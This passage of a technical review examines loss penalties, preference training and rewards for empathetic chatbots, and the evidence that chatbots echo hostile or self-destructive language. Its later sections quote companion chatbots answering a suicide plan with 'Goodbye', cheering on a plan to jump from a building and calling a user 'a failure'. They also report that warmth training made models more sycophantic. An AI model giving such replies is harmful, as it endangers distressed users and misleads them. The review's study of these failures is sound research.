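The best possible empathy score is zero, and a chatbot could get it by repeating the user's opening line word for word. If the user wrote "I ruin everything", the reply "You ruin everything" would score close to the maximum. So the score rewards echoing the user's words as well as mirroring their emotions. It is also almost the same quantity as the emotional distance in the guidance term, so training a model with that term trains it to do well on this test.

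The guidance score has a different flaw because it adds up all three scales. In Russell and Mehrabian's scores for whole emotions, anger totals 1.67, a neutral mood 1.50 and sadness 0.89, so a user who went from neutral to angry would raise the guidance score. The simulated user is a problem here too, because PLATO-2 can't be hurt and may use cheerful words only because the chatbot did.

Wang and colleagues defend the automatic scores by arguing that models with better human ratings also scored better. This is true of the two best models, but not of the rest. MIME's guidance score is 0.09 higher than the original PLATO-2's (0.077 against −0.012), although the crowd workers rated PLATO-2 slightly higher (0.32 against 0.30). The original and the ordinarily fine-tuned PLATO-2 differ by only 0.004 in empathy score, but by 12 percentage points in human ratings. The size of a gap in the automatic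 scores therefore does not reliably indicate the size of the gap in human ratings.

### Removing one term at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a method to see what they contributed. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty alone, the guidance term alone, and both together. They also trained two models on a million randomly selected examples instead of PosEmoDial.

| Training data | Added terms | Guidance score | Empathy score | Sum |
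|---|---|---|---|---|
| PosEmoDial | neither | 0.090 | −0.185 | −0.095 |
| PosEmoDial | penalty only | 0.068 | −0.177 | −0.109 |
| PosEmoDial | guidance term only | 0.065 | −0.134 | −0.069 |
| PosEmoDial | both | 0.160 | −0.126 | 0.034 |
| random | neither | −0.011 | −0.191 | −0.202 |
| random | both | 0.072 | −0.139 | −0.063 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, each term alone slightly lowered the guidance score, but the two together nearly doubled it. The penalty lowered the score by 0.022 without the guidance term and raised it by 0.095 with it. The terms did not interact in this way on the empathy score, which the penalty improved by 0.008 and the guidance term by 0.051, whether or not the other term was present.

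Wang and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor result on its own to abrupt cheerfulness. They say the model answers an unhappy user with positive words without a gradual transition, which may not cheer the user up and can even offend. They attribute the guidance term's poor result on its own to replies so negative that they cancel out any benefit. They conclude that both terms are necessary.

The first explanation is plausible, but the paper includes no sample replies to support it, and the empathy score is slight evidence against it. If the penalty had made early replies to unhappy users abruptly cheerful, those replies should have moved further from the users' opening mood and worsened the score. The score improved slightly, from −0.185 to −0.177. That tiny change is an average over 100 openings, 67 of which weren't negative, so it doesn't refute the explanation. Scores for the 33 negative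 openings alone would have been a much better test.

The second explanation also lacks direct evidence. Another possible explanation, based on the formulas, is that the penalty supplies the direction that the guidance term lacks late in a conversation. The two terms would then work well together even if the penalty removed no insults from early replies. The guidance score covers only the second half of the conversation, which fits this explanation at least as well as the second.

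Both accounts may be explanations of noise. The gain from adding the penalty to the guidance term (0.095) is only slightly larger than the gap between MIME and the original PLATO-2 (0.089), and the crowd workers' ratings did not confirm that gap. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They also don't say which measure they used to choose the weights of the two terms. A model with only the guidance term might do better with a weight chosen for that model.

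The benefit of the full loss doesn't depend on PosEmoDial, since it raised the guidance score by 0.083 for models trained on random data, compared with 0.070 for those trained on PosEmoDial. The random data could also have been good for testing the penalty by itself, because its conversations didn't have to end happily and probably included more unkind replies. But Wang and colleagues trained models on it only with both terms or with neither.

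### The missing count of hurtful replies

A simple, direct test would have had human judges mark which replies to the 33 negative openings insulted the user, agreed with their self-blame or deepened their despair. Comparing the results for the model with both terms and the model with only the guidance term would have shown whether the penalty prevents such replies, as it was designed to.

Even so, 33 openings are too few to rule out a rare harm. If none of the 33 first replies were hurtful, the true rate could still be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level. A developer of a chatbot for people in distress would need hundreds or thousands of such openings, ideally including some that express self-hatred.

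### Later work

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or reused the penalty since 2022. Later work has also tried to move users gradually from a bad mood to a better one, but by other methods. *Positively transitioned sentiment dialogue corpus for developing emotion-affective open-domain chatbots* (2022) describes a chatbot fine-tuned on dialogues that turn more positive, which its developers identified using a classifier and the emojis in the messages. They selected dialogues much as PosEmoDial did, but trained the chatbot without the added loss terms. *Grafting Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Emotion Elicitation in Dialog Generation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also aims to combine empathy with encouragement, and does so by rewarding the model for positive reactions from users.

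The closest successor is Supporter, a system that Zhou, Chen and colleagues presented in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023). They cite Wang and colleagues and also use a cosine to change the chatbot's behaviour over the conversation. However, their rewards measure positive emotion with a classifier that processes whole messages, and none of these rewards penalises negative words. They use Mohammad's list only to sort words into positive and negative. They didn't compare Supporter with the earlier model, so their results can't show which approach works better.

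Their test improves on the original in one respect, because people played the user. Three crowd workers acted out 100 negative situations in conversation with the chatbots. They found Supporter more supportive than a strong rival, BlenderBot-Joint, in 59% of comparisons and less supportive in 34%. But the workers were still acting, and they chose the better chatbot without counting hurtful replies.

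Zhou and colleagues also warn that abrupt cheer, such as "Come on!", may cause resentment in someone who is still expressing negative emotions. Their results show that an automatic score can fail to detect this problem. MoEL came second on their main measure of emotional support, which they attribute to stock phrases such as "I am glad I could help you". In one of their examples, MoEL replied "I think that it is great you have a great job!" to a user who had just lost a job of ten years.

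Word lists are still used to score empathy, but with more safeguards. *ER-EDF* (2026), which concerns chatbots that respond to speech, calculates an empathy score from listed words, then reduces it with three penalty factors based on quantities such as the reply's length and the number of different listed words in it. Other systems now plan the content of a reply before the model writes it. In *EmoTrace* (2026), one component analyses the conversation using emotion-focused therapy and chooses a strategy, but is instructed not to write the reply itself. A language model again plays the person seeking help, and is instructed to thank the counsellor as soon as its emotions have subsided.

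## Training experiments with other penalties

Most weaknesses of the negative-emotion penalty come from scoring one word at a time. Other researchers have penalised or rewarded larger units: a sentence on a list, a mismatch between the reply's mood and the user's, or a whole reply that someone judged worse than another. Larger units can capture more of what makes a reply hurtful, but someone has to write the list or judge the replies. Hardly any of these experiments counted hurtful replies to distressed users, though several measured a penalty's harmful side effects.

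### A list of malicious sentences

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, penalised whole sentences. They worked with small recurrent networks, an older kind of dialogue model, and wrote a list of 500 malicious replies such as "you are stupid". For each sentence, a search program looked for an input that made the model likely to give that reply. When the program found one, He and Glass changed the model's parameters $\theta$ in two steps:

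$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{trigger}})$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\rho\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x_{\text{good}})$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The first step makes the malicious sentence less likely after the input that triggered it. The second is ordinary training on a human reply, weighted by $\rho$ (0.1 or 1, depending on the data), which preserves the model's general ability to converse. He and Glass repeated both steps until the sentence no longer counted as a "hit". They went through the whole list 20 times, searching for new triggers each time.

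A hit means that the model gave every word of the sentence a higher log-probability than it gives the average word of a real human reply. The sentence could therefore plausibly turn up when the program picks words at random, but the model didn't necessarily give it as a reply. For Switchboard, one of the three datasets, He and Glass used the sentence's average log-probability instead of that of its least likely word, because the stricter test produced very few hits.

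To see whether the training generalised, they wrote a second list of 500 malicious sentences and kept it out of training. They also tried adding machine-written paraphrases to the training list. The table shows the hit rates on the second list.

| Conversations | Before | 500 sentences | 500 more paraphrases | 2,000 more paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu (technical support) | 12.6% | 2% | 1.4% | 0% |
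| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 27.6% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles (film dialogue) | 36.6% | 12.2% | 7% | 6% |

On Ubuntu, the penalty made the model only slightly worse at predicting human text. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 59.5 to 62.1 with the longest list. The results are good evidence that a penalty can remove particular hurtful sentences and their close variants. However, the variants were very close. For example, the training list had "you are stupid" and the test list had "you are so stupid". The triggers were also odd. The one for "you have no money" was a remark about Photoshop and Skype, so we can infer little from the hit rates about how the model would answer someone in distress.

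The penalty also made common words such as "you" and "are" too unlikely in ordinary conversation, because they occur in so many insults. He and Glass solved this by exempting six common words and the marker that ends a reply, so that in "i hate you", only "hate" receives the penalty.

This fix turns the sentence penalty partly back into a word penalty. The model has written only "i" when it chooses "hate", so penalising that choice also discourages "I hate that this happened to you". A list also can't identify replies that are cruel only in context. For example, "Yes, you do" is cruel in reply to "I ruin everything" but harmless in reply to "Do I need a ticket?"

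### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed a similar penalty for a different problem, the tendency of language models to repeat themselves. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended it to dialogue and gave it a general form:

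$$L = L_{NLL} - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{w \in N_t} b_w \log\big(1 - p(w \mid c, r_{<t})\big)$$

$N_t$ is the set of words to avoid at position $t$, $b_w$ sets how strongly to penalise each one, and $\lambda$ is the overall weight. The penalty on a word is zero when its probability is zero, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Setting $b_w$ to zero for "you" and "are" would have the same effect as He and Glass's list of exempt words.

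The two methods differ in how strongly they push down a penalised word's logit, the model's score for the word before softmax. If the word's probability is $p$, the gradient on the logit has size $1-p$ in negative training and $p$, times the weights, with the unlikelihood loss. At a probability of 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.01 before weighting. Negative training therefore pushes at almost full strength on a word that is already rare, so He and Glass needed a stopping rule. With the unlikelihood loss, the push weakens by itself as the word becomes rarer.

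Ordinary word prediction also pushes down every word the person did not write, with a force of $p$, so an unlikelihood loss with a weight of 1 doubles that push for every word in the set. The negative-emotion penalty has about the same effect on "sadness", but slightly encourages anger. A developer using an unlikelihood loss could put "pathetic" in the set and leave "sadness" out.

When the unlikelihood loss makes a word less likely, most of the lost probability goes to words that were already likely. Unlike the negative-emotion penalty, it therefore doesn't favour cheerful words, and it doesn't favour kind ones either. If "pathetic" was the model's first choice and "useless" its second, penalising "pathetic" makes "useless" more likely.

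In an experiment that is relevant to echoing but had a different purpose, Li and colleagues penalised words that continued a phrase copied from earlier in the conversation. Together with a penalty on repetition within a reply, this cut the share of copied phrases from 11.3% to 3.5% on one dataset, with almost no change in perplexity. This penalty would discourage "You ruin everything" as an answer to "I ruin everything", but it would also discourage a chatbot from repeating a user's words to show understanding. Li and colleagues tested neither case.

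The researchers also applied the loss to whole replies that contradicted earlier statements, penalising each word of the bad reply. A developer could do the same with replies that people have labelled hurtful, including ones like "Yes, you do", because people label each reply in the context of its conversation.

Later results suggest that negative training and the unlikelihood loss can both badly damage a chatbot's writing. *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* (2022) tested them as ways to reduce dull, frequent replies such as "I don't know". On everyday conversations, a score for overlap with human replies fell from 0.395 to 0.183 with negative training and to 0.187 with the unlikelihood loss. Three people also compared replies to 50 messages. They judged the paper's own method more fluent than negative training in 91% of comparisons and more fluent than the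 unlikelihood loss in 93%. Compared with ordinary training, they judged it more fluent in 15% and tied in 76%.

The paper attributes part of the damage to a loophole in the penalty on frequent replies. A dull reply escaped the penalty if it ended with a rare, meaningless string of words. Penalising insults should harm fluency less, because they are much rarer than "I don't know", and the small rise in perplexity on Ubuntu suggests this too. But a model can similarly lower any penalty on exact wording by rephrasing an insult.

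### Matching the user's mood or improving it

Researchers have disagreed more about penalties on a reply's mood, and some have trained models with opposite aims. In *Affective Neural Response Generation*, Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2017) used Warriner's word list to measure the distance between the average valence, arousal and dominance of a message and those of the reply so far. One of their loss functions penalised this distance and another rewarded it.

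They argued for penalising emotional distance between a message and its reply because people tend to answer in kind. A friendly message usually gets a friendly reply, and provocation usually gets anger or contempt. Answering in kind is a poor goal for a chatbot that talks to upset people, though it may be how people converse. They argued for rewarding distance partly because a chatbot meant to entertain shouldn't always agree with the user's mood. Wang and colleagues later combined the two ideas in a guidance term that changes sign partway through the conversation.

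Zaranis, Paraskevopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *EmpBot*, chose mirroring. Like the developers of MIME, they assumed that an empathetic chatbot should show the speaker's own emotion. A classifier inside their model turns the conversation and the reply into lists of numbers that represent their sentiment, $u$ and $v$. The mirroring term is

$$L_{sim} = 1 - \cos(u, v)$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The total loss adds this term and a term for recognising the user's sentiment to ordinary word prediction. When the user is sad, the mirroring term favours a sad reply, so it works against the negative-emotion penalty.

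Raters preferred EmpBot to the same model without the two added terms. On empathy, they chose it in 66% of comparisons when the survey showed the speaker's general sentiment and in 59% when it showed the specific emotion. They also chose it in 64% of comparisons on relevance and fluency, so they may simply have found its replies better overall. Zaranis and colleagues did not test the mirroring and recognition terms separately or ask whether any reply was hurtful.

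A classifier that processes whole sentences should handle negation better than a word list, but neither can distinguish sympathy from contempt.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic and Emotionally Positive Conversation Systems with an Emotion-specific Query-Response Memory*, argued that imitating a sad user can make the sadness worse and that blunt cheer can hurt the user again. In their example, a fan is mourning the basketball player Kobe Bryant. They thought a chatbot would deepen the gloom by saying it is heartbroken too, and that "Come on, cheer up" would be crude. They wanted the chatbot to express sympathy and then say something hopeful.

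Their chatbot first detects one of seven emotions in the message. It then consults a memory for that emotion, in which each entry links a group of similar messages to a learned way of responding. One or more entries produce a strategy, in the form of a list of numbers, which guides a separate model that writes the reply. The training loss is

$$L = L_{SM} - \alpha\,P(\text{reply is positive})$$

where $L_{SM}$ trains the strategy to produce replies like those in the data and a sentiment classifier supplies the probability. Tian and colleagues froze the writing model during this stage. The reward for positivity therefore changes the strategy, without directly changing how likely the writing model finds each word.

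On Chinese social media conversations, a classifier rated 81.3% of one version's replies positive. Without the sentiment reward, the share was 75.9%, and the replies overlapped slightly less with human ones. Five raters gave the two full versions 2.93 and 3.18 out of 5 for emotion, compared with 2.45 for an ordinary transformer, but they didn't score the version without the reward. The emotion score also combined positivity with empathy, so a cheerful reply could have earned some of the points without being very empathetic.

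These results don't settle the disagreement. Zaranis and colleagues showed that people can prefer a model trained to mirror, and Tian and colleagues showed that rewarding positivity produces more positive replies without an obvious loss of quality. Each group evaluated the trait it was trying to produce, and the two studies used different data and languages. Neither group reported separate results for distressed users.

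The next table shows what the formulas imply for three replies to "I ruin everything".

| Method | "That sounds painful." | "Yes, you do." | "Cheer up!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-emotion penalty | discourages "painful" | little effect | favours "cheer" |
| Negative training (He and Glass) | no effect | penalised only if listed | no effect |
| Mirroring term (Zaranis and colleagues) | favoured | depends on the classifier | penalised |
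| Sentiment reward (Tian and colleagues) | discouraged | depends on the classifier | rewarded |

None of them reliably favours the first reply over both of the others. A person who saw the conversation could rank all three in seconds, which is the main advantage of training on human or expert judgements of whole replies.

### Preference training on whole replies

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, one better and one worse. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. If $y^+$ is the better reply, $y^-$ the worse one and $p_0$ the model before training, the loss for one pair is

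$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(k\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid c)}{p_0(y^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid c)}{p_0(y^- \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $k$ is a constant. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the better reply. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. With $k = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.31 when the bracket reaches 10, a shift in the odds by a factor of about 22,000. As the bracket grows, the pair has less effect on training.

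DPO also reduces the problem with common words. Suppose the better reply is "You sound exhausted" and the worse one is "You are pathetic". Both start with "You" in the same conversation, so the probability of that word cancels out in the subtraction. The penalty falls where the replies diverge, without any list of exempt words. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the replies, so the better reply can also become less likely if the worse one falls further.

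In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used DPO to make Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, express less distress of its own, such as despair and self-criticism when users kept rejecting its answers. They did not study insults to users or replies to upset users, but their result is still useful as a test of how precisely DPO can remove negative emotional language from a modern model.

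Researchers gave Gemma tasks such as impossible number puzzles, told it repeatedly that its answers were wrong, and had another model rate its frustration from 0 to 10. Over 70% of Gemma's eight-turn conversations on these puzzles reached a score of at least 5. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

To obtain calm replies, Soligo and colleagues added reassuring remarks to the prompts, kept the replies that scored 0 or 1, and deleted the remarks. They paired 280 of the calm replies with frustrated replies to the same puzzles. After the model was trained on the pairs once, the average share of replies scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including ordinary questions with no puzzle. The model's scores didn't fall on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, truthfulness or emotional understanding.

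Extreme outbursts almost disappeared after training, even though the training examples were surprisingly mild. About two thirds of the rejected replies scored only 3, and one "calm" reply that scored 0 included the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Developers may therefore not need to collect the worst replies to prevent them, although this hasn't been tested for insults.

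Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the words in good examples, did not reduce Gemma's frustration when Soligo and colleagues used 650 calm replies mixed with 500 general ones. Another version, trained on replies in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, showed slightly more frustration. They suspect this was partly because the replies got longer, which left more room for emotional remarks. On one set of puzzles, the average reply grew from 447 words to 836 and 1,074 in the two versions, compared with 433 after DPO.

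Another possible explanation is that the word-prediction loss rewards the good reply without identifying a bad one. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the two methods used different examples and training settings. Still, it suggests that training only on kind replies may not remove hurtful ones.

DPO was also less effective when Soligo and colleagues started the model partway through a very frustrated reply, with 38% of its continuations still scoring at least 5. They question whether training should aim for almost no negative emotion, and warn that it might hide an internal state instead of removing it. In Gemma, though, they found signs that the internal state had weakened too.

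No test directly measured whether the calmer Gemma still acknowledges pain, which matters for a chatbot that talks to distressed people. The emotional understanding test doesn't measure this well, because a model can identify grief correctly and still answer it coldly.

### Preference pairs from emotional support

In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to emotional support conversations from ESConv, in which human supporters follow strategies such as asking a question or offering reassurance. They first fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on these conversations, then paired the models' poor replies with the human ones. Three psychologists explained examples of common errors, and a language model used those examples to sort the remaining replies.

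The resulting 11,887 pairs cover three errors: lack of empathy (4,371), shifting the emotion too early (3,600) and stock phrases (3,916). The second category makes these pairs very different from a penalty on negative words, because it can teach a model not to turn cheerful too soon. None of the categories covers insults or agreement with a user's self-blame. The human replies averaged 125 characters and the rejected ones 84, so a model could have partly learned to prefer longer replies.

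Zhang and colleagues found that a whole reply can be too large a unit to penalise. If a rejected reply asks a sensible question in a cold tone, training against it discourages the question as well as the coldness. In their experiments, training on pairs in which the rejected reply had a good strategy but bad wording produced a more lopsided choice of strategies than training on pairs in which the rejected reply had both a bad strategy and bad wording. He and Glass found the same kind of side effect with "you" in "i hate you".

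To solve this, they trained one model to choose the strategy and another to write the reply, each with its own pairs. They report that this gave better replies than training both together. However, a language model scored the replies for empathy, and those scores don't measure how often a reply would have hurt someone.

*ER-EDF* also separates the strategy from the wording, but without any penalty. This system for spoken conversation estimates the user's emotion from their voice and places it on scales of valence and arousal. It then uses a fixed table to choose a strategy for regulating the emotion. The strategy for anger or fear is to calm the user down, and for sadness it is to acknowledge the feeling without minimising it. The system adds the strategy to the prompt of an existing speech model and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

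Here arousal is used to help determine what the user needs, whereas the negative-emotion penalty favours replies that increase it. In tests with five speech models, raters preferred the *ER-EDF* replies to those prompted by a general request for empathy in 65% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The evidence is modest, with 240 judgements from six people.

An ablation with one of the models suggests that the strategies matter more than the emotion label. Telling the model the user's emotion without a strategy made little difference to automatic scores, while the strategies improved them even without the label. But the scores measure how closely replies resemble model-written empathetic ones and their use of words from an empathy list, so they too could miss a reply like "Yes, you do".

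### Rewards for emotional support, and measures of harm

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models for emotional support. The model writes replies, and training makes those with higher scores more likely. Unlike a mathematics problem, a conversation about grief has no correct answer to check against, so another model often scores the replies by written criteria, as *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The paper criticises the usual practice of keeping these criteria fixed, because the same user may need reassurance at first, understanding later and practical advice at the end.

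*MICA* (2026) bases its reward on a simulated user's reaction. After each reply, the system estimates how far the user's psychological state is from a target. If $d_t$ is that distance after reply $t$, the reward is

$$R_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

A reward based on $d_t$ alone would favour a poor reply to someone already doing well over a good reply to someone still in despair. Rewarding the change in distance instead gives each reply credit for its own effect. In principle it would also penalise "Yes, you do", since a user who read it should feel worse. The method depends on the simulated user reacting as a person would, a weakness it shares with the original test of the negative-emotion penalty.

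*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) has judges compare conversations for "potential harm", which includes invalidating the user, unsafe guidance and inappropriate pressure. This is much closer to what should be measured than sentiment is. But the judges only decide which of two conversations carries less risk, and the safer one may still contain a cruel reply.

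*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) scores the risk that a reply makes the user dependent or pressures them. In a pilot test, one person preferred the new system to ordinary fine-tuning in 14 of 24 cases. Random choices would favour the new system at least that often about 27% of the time, so this is very weak evidence, as the paper more or less acknowledges. The fine-tuned model also scored notably worse on both risks in ten real support conversations than in synthetic ones, which is a reason to distrust tests that use only invented users.

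The best measurements of harm come from an experiment on warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model replies in 3,667 exchanges to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on these exchanges. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers, including medical questions. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.

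The warm models were also more sycophantic. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Ibrahim and colleagues used factual beliefs, not beliefs like "I ruin everything", so they didn't test echoing directly. But a model that agrees more readily with a sad user's mistakes might also agree more readily with their self-blame, and it could do so using only gentle words.

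Standard tests mostly didn't detect the problem. The warm models scored about the same as before on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one of the two tests. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The calmer Gemma's unchanged scores are therefore only partly reassuring. Soligo and colleagues did include TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the warm models' error rate was 8.4 points higher. Gemma's score didn't fall, but they didn't add expressions of sadness to the questions.

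Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the test, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Training a model to use less emotional language therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate. The experiment didn't measure whether a distressed person would find the cold replies comforting.

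## What recorded conversations show about echoing

Recorded conversations are better evidence of how often chatbots hurt distressed users than the training experiments, which only show what a penalty can change in a model. In the recorded conversations, chatbots do echo hostile and self-destructive language, mostly by agreeing with it or playing along, and often without using a hurtful word. How common this is remains uncertain, because most of the records come from users who chose to share something unusual.

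Some chatbots also insult users who haven't written anything hostile. Mirroring can't explain these insults, and a different remedy may work against them. Researchers should therefore count them separately, but few do.

### Agreement with offensive comments on Reddit

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) presents ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. Crowd workers marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it. People agreed with offensive comments in 42% of their replies, compared with 13% for safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment often don't answer it at all. If so, a model trained on such threads would miss their disapproval, because it learns only from the replies that people wrote.

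Two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, then continued the same threads. DialoGPT is a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and GPT-3 is a general model from OpenAI. Both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but DialoGPT is still relevant to any penalty on words because its developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, much as Wang and colleagues later did with theirs. Of DialoGPT's 179 offensive replies in ToxiChat, only six (3.35%) contained anything from a list of 378 bad words and phrases, compared with 40% of GPT-3's offensive replies and 66% of Reddit users'. The filter seems to have removed most of the profanity, but DialoGPT still produced many offensive replies.

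Baheti and colleagues also tried to train the tendency out of DialoGPT. Their most effective method was to fine-tune it on replies that classifiers had rated inoffensive and neutral towards the previous comment. Two people then judged replies to 250 offensive threads. The numbers in brackets are counts out of 250 replies, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Agreed with the offensive comment | Offensive reply |
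|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% (53) | 26.0% (65) |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies | 17.2% (43) | 18.4% (46) |
| Blender | 26.0% (65) | 13.6% (34) |

Fine-tuning cut agreement by 19% and offensive replies by 29%, relative to their initial rates. The fall in agreement amounts to ten replies in 250 and could well be due to chance.

Blender, a Facebook chatbot, was trained partly on polite and empathetic conversations. It was the least offensive of the models that people judged, but it agreed with offensive comments most often, with openings such as "I know right?". It agreed with an offensive comment in at least 31 replies that the judges didn't consider offensive in themselves.

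Something similar happened when Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on replies selected only for being inoffensive. According to their classifiers, the share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, while agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. The classifiers were not very accurate at detecting agreement, so the rise may not be real. Still, both results suggest that training a chatbot to be polite doesn't stop it from echoing and may encourage it.

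The offensive comments in ToxiChat mostly attacked groups of people, public figures or other Reddit users. The data therefore show how models respond to hostility towards others, but not how they respond to a distressed user who writes "I ruin everything".

### Mirrored emotions in companion chats

Conversations with companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance, are closer to the case Wang and colleagues had in mind. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 30,000 screenshots that users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The excerpts are short, with a median of five turns.

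A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. For each emotion, Chu and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the score of a chatbot's reply from the score of the user turn just before it. In its standard form, such a regression is

$$y_{d,t} = c + b\,x_{d,t} + u_d + \varepsilon_{d,t}$$

Here $x_{d,t}$ is the score of the user's turn $t$ in dialogue $d$, and $y_{d,t}$ is the score of the reply. The constant $c$ is the same for all dialogues, $u_d$ adjusts for some dialogues being angrier or happier throughout, and $\varepsilon_{d,t}$ is the remaining error. The slope $b$ measures mirroring. At a slope of 1, the reply's score would rise as much as the user's, and at 0 it wouldn't change with the user's score.

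| Emotion | Slope | Chatbots' average compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| joy | 0.333 | higher |
| love | 0.308 | no clear difference |
| optimism | 0.191 | higher |
| sadness | 0.166 | higher |
| disgust | 0.118 | lower |
| anger | 0.113 | lower |
| fear | 0.089 | no clear difference |
| surprise | 0.068 | no clear difference |

The chatbots mirrored joy about three times as strongly as anger. If a user's anger score rose from 0 to 0.9, the reply's score would rise by 0.10 on average. The chatbots' replies were less angry than users' messages overall, but they became angrier than the chatbots' own average after a user's first very angry turn.

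Slopes this far below 1 look more like weak mirroring of users' emotions than the amplification Chu and colleagues describe. The true slopes are probably somewhat larger, because random classifier errors make such relationships look weaker than they are. An average slope can also hide rare but serious cases. A slope of 0.113 could mean that every reply became slightly angrier, or that one reply in nine fully matched the user's anger and the rest didn't react. The anger score also doesn't show whether the chatbot was angry at the user or on the user's behalf.

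Chu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sort the chatbots' replies to hostile messages into five types, including refusing, retaliating and playing along. The chatbots played along with about 45% of harassing messages and 60% to 70% of sexual and violent ones. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time, except in response to messages about self-harm, where polite refusals rose to about 12%.

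The 45% figure is uncertain because only 61.3% of the labels were correct when two people checked 100 of them. If the harassment labels are equally unreliable and all the errors run in the same direction, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 84%. "Playing along" also includes flirtation, so it doesn't strictly measure echoing.

The selection of the conversations is an even bigger problem, because people post screenshots that are funny, shocking or touching. People in these forums often posted them for the joke. Humour and entertainment made up over a quarter of the topics in other users' comments on the harmful replies. Some users probably provoked the chatbot to get a good screenshot. The slopes may still fairly describe how chatbots reacted in these excerpts, but the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

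### A word penalty applied to four real replies

Chu and colleagues print several harmful messages with the chatbots' replies. Four of them make a useful test of any penalty on negative words.

| What the user had written | Reply | Words that a list would probably mark as unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| a plan to end their life that night | "Goodbye" | none, or a mildly sad one |
| that it is funny to laugh at minorities | "I totally agree." | none |
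| an obscene insult to the chatbot | "screams in rage WHAT IS YOUR PROBLEM?!" | screams, rage, problem |
| that they had murdered the chatbot's family | "You monster! Im very mad at you!" | monster, mad |

The first two replies are the worst, yet they contain almost no words that a word penalty would catch. A word list may score "goodbye" as slightly sad, but a penalty heavy enough to suppress it here would also stop the chatbot from ending a normal conversation. "I totally agree" is harmful only because of what the user had just said.

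The hateful remark would probably also distort the measurement of the user's mood. "Funny" and "laugh" are pleasant words, so the message's average score could be pleasant. If the emotion classifier also misread the message as pleasant, the negative-emotion penalty would be almost switched off, and the guidance term would push the reply towards the same amused mood.

The angry replies contain more words that a word penalty could act on, but the calculations for "rage" and "anger" suggest that the penalty as Wang and colleagues wrote it would have little effect on them. The reply to the supposed murderer is the least objectionable of the four, since anger is a reasonable response to a murder. Four replies selected for being striking can't show how often a penalty would fail, but they do show that it can fail completely on the most dangerous kind of reply.

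### Abuse that users did not provoke

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) distinguishes most clearly between echoing and unprompted abuse. It examines who started the harmful behaviour in 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika that users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. When one user asked what Replika had learned about them, it answered "You're a failure", which is unprompted abuse. When another user wrote about jumping off a tall building, Replika replied "LETS DO IT!!!", echoing a self-destructive idea in a cheerful tone.

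The paper counts types of behaviour but not who started them, so it doesn't show which problem is more common. Its categories still give some idea of the role hurtful words play. The percentages below are shares of all excerpts, calculated from the published counts.

| Behaviour | Excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 | 3.8% |
| verbal abuse of the user or others | 658 | 1.9% |
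| encouraging or trivialising self-harm | 304 | 0.9% |

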